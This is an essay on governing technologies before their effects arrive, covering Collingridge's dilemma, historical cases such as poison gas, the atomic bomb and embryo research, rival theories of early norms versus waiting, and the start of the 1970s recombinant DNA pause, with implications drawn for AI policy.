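# Early governance of technology: what past cases show and what they mean for AI

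## The question and how to judge an answer

Early governance of a technology means the rules, pledges and institutions that people create before the technology has its main effects on the world. Diplomats have signed treaties against weapons that no army had yet used in war, and biologists have stopped their own experiments until they could agree on precautions. People who do this give something up, or ask others to, because of a harm they expect. Scholars disagree about how much early rules shaped what people did once the technology worked, and about whether less harm followed.

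Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the dispute urgent, because governments and companies are now writing rules for systems that nobody has built. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. Less than three months earlier, the most optimistic of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate.

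On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out a plan to reach one through the G20 in 2027. Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. In the letter, which The Straits Times quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute described present safety techniques as having "significant limitations". The institute also said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human oversight. So the government has perhaps a year or two to act on an uncertain warning about machines whose faults nobody has yet observed.

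### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, set out the standard version of this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. The information problem is that early on, people can still change the technology but cannot tell what it will do. The power problem is that later, they can see what it does, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

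*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the leaded petrol or the effect on social life. By the time these effects were obvious, decades later, it was hard to do much about them. He attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on an established one, so that changing it means changing many others.

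Money and politics make the problem harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the benefits of an innovation tend to come soon and go to particular people, who then defend it, while the harms tend to come late and fall on everyone. Forecasts can make matters worse. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations just in case, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth in demand then seems to prove the planners right.

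Genus and Stirling complain that far more authors invoke the dilemma than engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, he did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, but he thought better prediction would not solve it. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the effects of a new technology, so planners cannot calculate which choice has the best expected result. He therefore worked on the power problem and asked how people could keep a technology easy to change.

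His answer was to make decisions "corrigible", meaning that people can discover an error quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage in the meantime, and that they can fix it quickly and at small expense. It follows that planners should keep rival designs alive so that society does not depend on one, and should prefer many small units to a few enormous ones. Where they cannot tell what it would cost to undo a choice, they should pick the option with the lower fixed costs. They should also keep monitoring a technology after it has become established, and avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Collingridge tested these ideas on nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, all of which he judged too big and rigid to correct.

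Applied to governance, this argument favours revisable rules over both strict control at the outset and leaving a technology alone until the evidence is in. A revisable rule is made with a set way to tighten, relax or drop it as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists this kind of flexible regulation as one escape from the dilemma. It also lists one that Collingridge would have distrusted, which is to study, as early as possible, the different futures a technology might bring and how people in them would react to different regulations.

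Croy found a serious flaw in the advice. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, so somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring for it either. Someone who knew nothing about the future would have no reason to prefer the path that was easiest to correct. Croy's solution was to deny that ignorance is total. Some forecasts are more reliable than others, and an engineer in 1990 could predict much more about the electric car than an engineer in 1908 could about the petrol car. Where people know very little, Croy argued, they should develop a range of options and make sure that some are easy to reverse.

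The objection seems to hold against Collingridge's strongest claim, that prediction early in a technology's life is impossible. A weaker form of his advice survives, and the severity of the dilemma has to be judged case by case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from environmental regulation. The information problem is mild when a new machine does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a pollutant that chemists already understand. Late control can also work, as when regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards, provided that nature doesn't collapse suddenly in the meantime. The article lists three kinds of risk as hard to manage: those that work through newly discovered mechanisms, those that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities.

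The speed of AI development adds another difficulty. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses the dilemma alongside the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. With generative AI, many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

### Three terms and four tests

A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a given role should or should not do, whether or not it is written into law. In 1940, for example, many American physicists expected one another to keep sensitive findings about nuclear fission out of the journals.

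Lead time is the number of years between the first organised rule or warning and the moment the technology can do what the rule concerns. The physicists' secrecy campaign began in 1939 and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, so its lead time was six years.

The binding moment is the point at which a rule first forbids something that people can do and want to do. In 1979, a US ethics board proposed a fourteen-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. The limit did not restrict researchers until 2016, when they learned to keep embryos alive for nearly that long. The binding moment can come after the lead time ends, because a technology may work for years before many people want to use it in the forbidden way.

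Arguments about early governance often go wrong because one side points to a signed document and the other to a later disaster, as if the two bore on the same claim. Four separate questions keep them apart:

1. Did the people concerned adopt a norm?
2. Did they obey it after its binding moment?
3. Did harm fall as a result?
4. Was it the right harm?

Adoption is the easiest to check, because treaties, guidelines and company policies are written down. Obedience is harder to check. Good conduct before the binding moment doesn't show that anyone is obeying the rule, and good conduct after it may reflect a selection effect, in which the only people who accepted the rule were those who would have behaved that way anyway. For example, a hundred laboratories could all keep a pledge against an experiment that none of them ever planned to do, and the pledge would have changed nothing.

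The answer to the question about harm depends on what would have happened without the rule or warning. Nobody can observe that directly, so historians estimate it from countries or firms that stayed outside the rule, from plans people had made before it, and from the timing of any change. Harm can also decrease without anyone adopting a norm, for instance because a warning led engineers to find a safer substitute. The last question covers rules that worked as intended but either targeted a danger that was never real or drew attention away from a worse one.

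The answers to these questions can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose chemists foresee a scent that makes shoppers spend more, and forty perfume makers publicly pledge never to sell it to shops. For ten years nobody breaks the pledge, because nobody can make the scent, so a journalist who checked in the ninth year would report perfect compliance. In the eleventh year a laboratory succeeds, and half of the signatories begin selling the scent to supermarkets as an air freshener. The other half hold back, but a newcomer that never signed takes their customers, and household debt climbs as fast as it does in a neighbouring country that had no pledge. Doctors then discover that the scent's worst effect is lung disease among cashiers, which the pledge did not mention. The perfume makers did adopt a norm, so the answer to the first question is yes, but the answers to all the others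 are no.

### How far ahead people saw the danger

The cases that bear on the argument differ greatly in lead time.

| Case | First organised warning or rule | When the capability arrived | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human embryos in the laboratory | 1979: US ethics board proposes a fourteen-day limit | 2016: embryos survive twelve to thirteen days | 37 years |
| Inherited gene editing | 1982: Council of Europe's assembly asserts a right to an unaltered genetic inheritance | 2018: first babies from edited embryos | 36 years |
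| Poison gas | 1899: Hague declaration against gas projectiles | 1915: first large-scale use | 16 years |
| Atomic bomb | 1939: physicists campaign for secrecy | 1945: first explosion | 6 years |
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes between organisms) | 1973: biologists ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazard | 1972: first spliced molecule | None |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974: two chemists publish a warning about chlorofluorocarbons | About 1930: the chemicals go on sale | None |
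| Climate change | 1965: science advisers warn the US president | Coal and oil already in use | None |
| Self-copying nanomachines | 1986: Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* | Not yet | 40 years so far |
| Quantum codebreaking | 1994: Peter Shor shows that a quantum computer could break common codes | No such machine publicly known | 32 years so far |
| Mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) | 2024: scientists publish a joint warning | Not yet | 2 years so far |
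| AI that outdoes the best AI researchers | 2015: open letter on research to keep AI safe | Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 | About 12 years, if the forecast holds |

Seven of these capabilities have arrived. People foresaw only two of them more than twenty years ahead, and both concern human embryos. In three cases the warning came after the technology existed. Ozone and climate still count as early governance because, although the chemicals and fuels were in use before anyone organised a warning, most of the damage lay ahead. The long waits in the lower rows are hard to interpret, since the lead time for something that never arrives would keep growing forever.

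The figures also depend on what counts as a warning. The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and tried to keep the patent secret, which would make the atomic bomb's lead time eleven years instead of six. H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic war in 1914, which would make it thirty-one. Both appear in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a search for past efforts that resemble work on AI safety, including by starting at least fifteen years before the expected danger. All four of its examples concern nuclear weapons.

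Other searches have also found few cases. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found six efforts at self-governance that seemed relevant to AI and were reasonably well documented. Self-governance here means rules that researchers or companies make for themselves with little government involvement. The report attributed the scarcity mostly to the small number of powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses, many of which governments developed themselves. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counted at least two occasions on which scientists called for a moratorium (an agreed pause on a line of work until stated conditions are met) while they held a meeting to settle the issues. Because there are so few cases, and nobody records the dangers that no one foresaw, averages mean little and any argument has to rest on the details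 of each case.

There are four competing explanations for that detail. Advocates of acting early hold that norms are easiest to establish while few people have money or careers at stake, and that those norms continue to guide conduct after the technology works. Advocates of waiting hold that people who regulate before they have evidence tend to guess wrong, and would do better to regulate harms they can measure. A third camp holds that states and companies keep early rules only where doing so does little harm to their interests. The fourth holds that early rules mainly serve the scientists, firms and governments that write them, by preventing stricter control from outside or by shutting out rivals.

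## The case for acting early

People who favour acting early mostly accept that nobody can predict what a technology will do. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, built a school of thought called anticipatory governance on that premise. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), he traces "anticipate" to the Latin for taking possession of something beforehand, and he uses it to mean acquiring an ability rather than making a forecast. He wants a whole society to be able to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". For him, that takes foresight, which means writing several plausible futures for people to debate, as well as engagement with the public and integration, in which social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. He thinks these activities succeed only in combination.

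Guston places his approach between two positions he considers too simple. Some people would let inventors go ahead and leave everyone else to adapt. Others would ban the technology, like the campaigners who called for a halt to research on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) until it met health and safety conditions. The options in between include licences, liability rules, standards, codes of conduct and choices inside the laboratory. In a 2011 lecture, *Anticipatory Governance*, he added research funding and tax credits.

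Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, proposes "preventive security governance" in *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016). This means writing specific global norms, based on existing international law, wherever the rules are missing or vague. She applies it to armed drones, cyber attacks and autonomous weapons. For autonomous weapons, she wants a treaty that forbids states to let machines make the decision to kill. She argues that if states leave the matter to custom, rules will probably develop only in reaction to major events, after people have been harmed.

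Both require early rules to keep some force once the technology works. Research on international relations and science policy suggests six ways this could happen.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Suppose two rival states are considering a treaty against a weapon that neither can yet build. The first to build it will gain 4 units of security, and the other will lose 10. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning the race, the weapon is worth (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 10) = −3 to each. A ban is worth 0, so both sign. Once one state has a working prototype, it would lose 4 units by signing, so it refuses. The other state would still do better to pay it the equivalent of 5 units to stop, but the winner would have to trust that the payments would continue.

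Political scientists call the states' early ignorance a "veil of uncertainty". The economist Charles Kolstad argued that it gives a group of countries reason to agree sooner, because delay can leave them with a worse agreement, even though a single decision-maker who expects to learn more may have good reason to wait. He concluded that waiting can leave countries much worse off, not that they should do more than the costs and benefits justify.

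In other models, uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, considered states that must make costly changes to comply with an agreement. If the agreement fails, those changes may weaken a state's position in later bargaining, and states that cannot tell by how much have reason to avoid deep commitments. So uncertainty helps cooperation when it is about who will come out ahead on the technology, but not when it is about how the agreement will affect a state's own position.

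The veil also explains only why states sign, not why they comply. In the example, the state that wins the race still gains 4 by breaking the treaty, unless inspections, lost trade or a damaged reputation would outweigh that gain. If the veil made no difference, states would be as willing to sign after the race as before it. The leading state would withdraw soon after taking the lead if the veil only led states to sign.

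### A line that people return to

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station, because they expected the other person to think of it too. A simple early rule can become prominent in the same way. Anyone who wants to change it has to win agreement on a particular new line, and opponents can ask why the line should go there and not a little further on. Defenders of the fourteen-day limit on embryo research make this argument.

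Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, surveyed research on how states come to share norms. Several of the scholars they cite hold that clear, specific norms work better than ambiguous, complex ones, and that norms grow stronger by surviving challenges. It also helps if a new rule resembles an old one. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that it lasted partly because people associated gas with poison, which states had already prohibited. Finnemore and Sikkink add that campaigners create these connections, and work hard to make one line seem the obvious one. This is a reason to start before a rival line is widely accepted.

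The comparison with a meeting place is imperfect, because everyone who goes to Grand Central wants to meet, whereas a research limit burdens the people it stops. A prominent line can settle a dispute among people who all want some limit and disagree about where to put it, but it has much less influence over someone who wants none. If the early line had no influence, the committees that reviewed it would choose different numbers, depending on the science of the day. And if countries that had never heard of the line chose the same one anyway, its merits would explain its survival better than its age.

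### Experts who share a diagnosis

Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem often cannot tell what their country's interests are, so they ask specialists. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, described what happens when specialists in several countries agree, and called such a group an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with the problem. A profession may share only the standards and practices. Economists, for example, can use the same methods but disagree about what causes unemployment.

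When members of such a community advise different governments, the governments start negotiations with similar ideas of what is wrong. The experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they continue to shape policy. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Haas's study of the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

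Haas thought experts have the most influence when officials are regulating something for the first time and have no strong views about it, which is a reason to act early. The first decision then sets a pattern, since organisations seldom reconsider their choices unless a crisis forces them to. In the 1970s, for instance, Norway's oil ministry applied its existing safety regulations for oil tankers to offshore rigs. Adler (1992) found a similar effect in nuclear arms control. The US government based its talks with the Soviet Union on the ideas of a group of American specialists, and those ideas grew into the agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles. The specialists belonged to several factions united mainly against common rivals, so a group of experts may not need complete agreement to have influence.

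Haas proposed demanding tests for his theory. He said researchers should compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. If the experts made no difference, policy would be much the same in both groups. Researchers should also compare policy before and after the experts arrived, identify credible outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out, and consider rival explanations.

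He also reported evidence against a strong version of the theory. Governments have often reacted differently to the same scientific consensus, as the United States and Britain did over the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. John Ikenberry, who studied the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement shaped policy only in areas with little political conflict. In talks on international commodity trade, the experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

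Garcia applies the idea to the AI researchers who signed an open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By Haas's account, a letter is a weak way to influence policy, because experts gain lasting influence through posts where they advise and draft.

### Campaigners and the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and the first Geneva Convention followed.

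The second stage, the "cascade", begins when enough states have joined. Finnemore and Sikkink put the threshold at about a third of all states, and seldom lower. It also matters which states join, because a rule against a weapon needs some of the countries that make it. Past the threshold, governments join for new reasons. They want their citizens to see them as legitimate, they want to belong, and their leaders want to be well regarded. In the last stage the norm becomes so familiar that nobody debates it, as with votes for women.

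The campaign for women's suffrage is their main evidence. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, all under strong pressure from domestic movements. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some that had no such movement. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December, although the United States refused.

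If governments were not responding to one another, adoption would still depend on domestic pressure after the threshold, and governments that broke the norm would feel no need to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which suggests that it recognised a norm it was refusing to follow. They also admit that nobody can say in advance when a norm will reach the threshold, so the theory is easy to apply to the past but of little help to someone deciding whether to start a campaign.

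These examples are imperfect cases of early governance because campaigners could point to existing harm. Land mines had been killing people for decades, and women had always lacked the vote. Garcia concedes that it is hard to build a campaign before a problem has appeared, when there is no evidence of it. By her count, states have pre-emptively banned only two weapons, one of which is the blinding laser.

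Advocates can reply that some future harms are easy to picture. Margaret Keck and Sikkink argued that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. By that reasoning, a campaign against machines that choose whom to kill has a better chance than one against a slow change in the labour market. Wording matters too. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", and did much better once they presented it as violence against women.

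### Funders, journals and training

A pledge can still influence researchers after the people who made it are gone if it becomes part of grant conditions, journal policies and courses. Finnemore and Sikkink describe professions as teaching people what to value as well as how to work. Doctors learn to put life first, for example, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain aims. Professional values can also lead people to resist new norms. Economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty projects because they could not express many of the costs and benefits in numbers.

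Guston's school tried to create such habits deliberately. A 2003 US law required large nanotechnology research centres to address the technology's effects on society, and required regular public input into research decisions. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, planned one centre to study those effects, at about $13 million. It then split the money, giving $6.2 million to Guston's centre at Arizona State and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. To fit the smaller budget, Arizona State dropped two of its four proposed research themes, including environmental health and safety.

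The centre trained ten doctoral students to work inside laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, where they discussed the social side of the research with the scientists during the work. Guston reports that scientists became more aware of their choices and that some changed their laboratory practice. A group designing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed the focus of its research after a workshop on possible futures. The centre also taught ethics courses and helped science doctoral students add a chapter on social effects to their dissertations.

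This is the most concrete evidence that outsiders can alter research while it is under way, but it comes from the director's side of the project and shows changes in practice, not reductions in harm. Guston later wrote in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) that the approach might not be a complete solution but could help steer technology towards humane ends. He also answered critics who thought that nanotechnology was too vague a target, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that working so closely with scientists made the approach's practitioners complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. An editorial by Aykut and colleagues in *Science & Technology Studies* raised the further problem that people who study possible futures may narrow the range of futures that anyone considers.

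If grants and courses were not turning pledges into routine, researchers would stop keeping them when the funding ended, and a paper that one journal refused would soon appear in another. Such habits do seem to fade. Stilgoe and Guston wrote in *Responsible research and innovation* that they had to restate old ideas about scientists' social responsibility partly because discussion of it had gone out of fashion.

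### From pledge to law

Voluntary rules give legislators a text to copy and some evidence that people can live with it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's study of self-governance, Jia Yuan Loke found that governments took over private rules in three of the six cases. After physicists withheld papers on fission, the US government made nuclear research secret by law in 1946. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, turned biologists' recommendations on recombinant DNA into conditions of its grants. After companies that make synthetic DNA agreed on standards, the US health department published its own. Garcia gives older examples. The rules protecting diplomats and the rules against piracy began as custom, and states later wrote them into treaties.

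A law lasts longer than a pledge because it binds newcomers who never signed the pledge, and because repealing it takes political effort. But officials can weaken a rule when they copy it. The health department's document on synthetic DNA, for example, was weaker than either of the industry's standards.

A voluntary rule that comes before a law may not have caused it. Loke found that researchers and companies often wrote rules because they expected the government to act if they didn't. In those cases, the prospect of a law led to the voluntary rule, and the government might have legislated anyway. This seems more likely if countries without a voluntary rule passed similar laws at about the same time, or if the law ignored the rule's terms.

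### What six cases can prove

Loke also asked what makes self-governance more likely. Starting with twenty possible cases from the internet, the academic literature and colleagues, Loke spent an hour or two on each and scored it 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led it, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it involved a technology. The overall score was a weighted average, with harm to third parties counting half as much as each of the other two criteria. Seven cases made the shortlist, but Loke dropped one, on air commerce, for lack of information.

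That left the physicists' secrecy campaign, the biologists' 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers, and efforts in synthetic biology, DNA manufacturing and nanotechnology. Loke judged the physicists and the 1975 conference the most successful, and identified five factors that seemed to help:

- The danger was prominent. The physicists' campaign gained support as war with Germany came closer, while nanotechnology had no comparable alarm and its effort failed.
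- The government looked likely to step in. This applied to most of the biological cases but apparently not to the physicists.
- The field was small. Leó Szilárd could write to many of the leading physicists himself, and four companies controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA.
- Gatekeepers helped. Journals held back papers, and large drug companies pressed DNA makers to screen their customers. Synthetic biologists had no such support, and their effort failed.
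- Respected scientists joined in. Enrico Fermi's reluctant decision to withhold a measurement on carbon was a turning point for the physicists.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors. Even if each factor were either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and the most successful efforts had nearly all of them. Most of the cases come from biology, so they may share other causes. Loke also looked only at fields where someone had attempted self-governance. To learn what makes self-governance more likely, one would also need to study fields that had a prominent danger and few researchers but where nobody attempted it.

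Loke also hoped to score whether the parties' interests conflicted, but could not find out enough in an hour per case. The study therefore can't show whether parties followed a rule despite having reason to break it, or whether the rule only required what already suited them. Loke presented the work as an unpolished summer project and was wary of drawing causal conclusions from it. It is most useful as a list of things to check in a detailed history.

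### The trouble with studying successes

The same weakness affects the larger theories. Suppose a hundred campaigns each have a devoted founder, and five succeed. A scholar who studies only those five will find a devoted founder every time, but this won't help the next founder, because the 95 failed campaigns had one too. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on Haas's idea had looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. According to Global Policy Journal's *Book Review*, Garcia's later book on military AI relies on earlier agreements that worked, including those on chemical weapons, the ozone layer and outer space.

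The theorists also studied failure. Haas included Ikenberry's study because it showed the limits of experts' influence. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young asked why states cooperate on some cross-border problems but fail to cooperate on seemingly similar ones.

In the most useful comparison, Finnemore and Sikkink note that many of the women who organised the campaign for the vote also ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol, which never reached a tipping point. The two campaigns shared people and methods, so devoted campaigners cannot be enough. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the campaign for the vote succeeded because it appealed to equality, which people in many cultures accept. This is plausible, but scholars proposed it after they knew the results. Price rejected a similar explanation for the taboo against chemical weapons, because he thought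 they were no more terrible than other weapons that states went on using.

Advocates of acting early can accept a low success rate if the attempt is cheap and the harm is large. A one-in-twenty chance of preventing a $1,000 loss is worth $50, so any campaign that costs less than $50 is worth starting. But the chance of success is hard to estimate because nobody has counted the campaigns that failed. The calculation also omits the cost of a successful rule if the harm was never going to happen.

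## The case for waiting, and the recombinant DNA record

People who would rather wait start from that omission. Most accept that new technologies do harm, but they object to writing rules before the harm appears. They argue that early rules tend to target the wrong danger, block benefits that nobody then gets to see, and prove hard to repeal.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls his alternative "permissionless innovation". Under this policy, inventors may build and sell things without asking anyone first, and courts and regulators deal with harms as they emerge. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (Mercatus Center), he argued that a policy of constant fear about hypothetical worst cases makes innovation less likely and stops people learning from experience. In a 2016 summary of the book on the Technology Liberation Front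 blog, he granted that many worries about drones, driverless cars and wearable devices were valid, but thought that acting on them in advance would do more damage.

Gans (2024), an economist, formalised the point about learning by modelling how fast a society should adopt AI when it does not yet know which harms matter. If regulators can learn this only by watching people use the technology, slower adoption also means slower learning. In the model, faster adoption is therefore generally better, especially if people can reverse it later. The result depends on regulators having no other way to learn. If they could find the harms in a laboratory, they would have less reason to hurry.

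Thierer allows exceptions. In a *Weekend Interview* for the R Street Institute, he said precaution has a better claim when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Requiring all five would rule out almost all early action, since a harm that is already probable and immediate leaves little lead time. His list gives little help with the hard cases, where the danger would be catastrophic and irreversible but looks unlikely or distant.

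### Wrong targets and lasting mistakes

*AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that lawmakers cannot write a good early rule for AI because AI is a large collection of different methods. It says their rules are either so broad that they catch useful products or so narrow that they miss new ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave more specific examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A law may label all of insurance "high-risk", although software that reads the text on a scanned form is fairly harmless compared with software that decides the claim. A law may also recognise only two kinds of decision, automated and human. A company that invents a good way for staff to supervise software then carries the same legal burden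 as a company with no supervision, so it has less reason to develop such methods.

According to a commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, such mistakes become obstacles that remain long after the technology has changed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes one example, US policy on encryption. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. They restricted exports of the software, proposed a built-in way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The officials' fear was reasonable, but they had no way to weigh it against benefits that did not exist yet.

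Early rules can also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that small drones spread quickly in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016, because uncertainty about the rules had been holding people back. They say their examples are arguments for flexible regulation, not against regulation.

In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked a House of Representatives working group for a firmer commitment, a pause on AI rules. A bill before Congress soon included one that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI, as the R Street Institute explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). The attempt had failed by early July. Ten years was an odd length for people who distrust early commitments, because legislators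 in 2025 were no better able than regulators to foresee the AI of 2035. Supporters could answer that general laws on fraud, injury and discrimination would still have applied, and that Congress could have ended the pause sooner.

### Preparing instead of preventing

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do a lot now. They draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who described four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because nobody can establish the risks before people deploy the systems. Liability does somewhat better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury. That leaves resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

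This means screening orders for synthetic DNA, finding and fixing weak points in hospital computers, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report accidents. Most of this has to happen in advance, so it is a kind of early governance. Unlike a ban, it requires few people to give anything up, and it is useful even if the feared danger never arrives. Safer hospital computers, for example, would stop human hackers too.

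They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, and that one discovery that made training cheap would defeat the policy and leave society with no other preparations. Their precedent is the internet, where self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers could take down the largest shopping sites. Engineers responded with better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted computers.

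They admit two weaknesses in their account. The early internet years were painful, and government help might have reduced the damage. Governments have also invested little in resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. If officials choose to prepare for a technology instead of restricting it, and then don't prepare, the public gets neither protection. Slow adoption of AI in the economy would not help much either, since attackers can use a new tool without first reorganising a company.

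### When waiting pays

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides need to believe. Suppose a danger has a 0.2 probability of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. Officials have three options.

They can make a fixed early rule, which adds 3 to the loss whether or not the danger is real. With probability q, the rule is well aimed and cuts the harm by 60%. Otherwise, it does not reduce the harm. The expected loss is 3 + 0.2 × (100 − 60q), or 23 − 12q.

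If they wait, they make a rule only if the danger proves real. The rule costs 10 and, because it comes late, cuts the harm by only 30%, from 100 to 70. The expected loss is 0.2 × (10 + 70), or 16.

They can make a revisable early rule. If the rule misses and the danger is real, they switch to the late rule. The expected loss is 3 + 0.2 × [40q + 80(1 − q)], or 19 − 8q.

| Chance that the early rule is well aimed (q) | Fixed early rule | Waiting | Revisable early rule |
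|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.4 | 16 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 16 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.4 | 16 | 12.6 |

The fixed rule beats waiting only if q exceeds 0.58, while the revisable rule does so if q exceeds 0.375. Officials who expect to aim well about half the time should therefore act early if they can revise the rule later and wait if they can't.

The chance that the danger is real and the effectiveness of a late rule matter as much. If that chance is below 0.075, waiting is better than even a perfectly aimed early rule, because the early rule's burden of 3 is so often wasted. If a late rule would achieve nothing, as with an organism that nobody can recall, the loss from waiting is the full 20 and the early rule needs a q of only 0.25. Thierer's side tends to assume that late control works, while advocates of acting early tend to assume that it doesn't.

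Narayanan and Kapoor share Collingridge's distrust of such probabilities. They would reject the figure of 0.2, since forecasters' guesses about AI disasters can differ by orders of magnitude. They are probably right that such a calculation can't settle AI policy, but it does show which facts to look for in a historical case. Biologists' attempt to govern gene splicing in the 1970s provides evidence on most of those facts.

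### The biologists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join genes from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step.

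The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules. In January 1973 about a hundred scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss tumour viruses, and found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead might be people with no part in the research.

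That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Until then, splicing had taken rare skill. Two researchers from Cambridge in England asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues for one day in April 1974.

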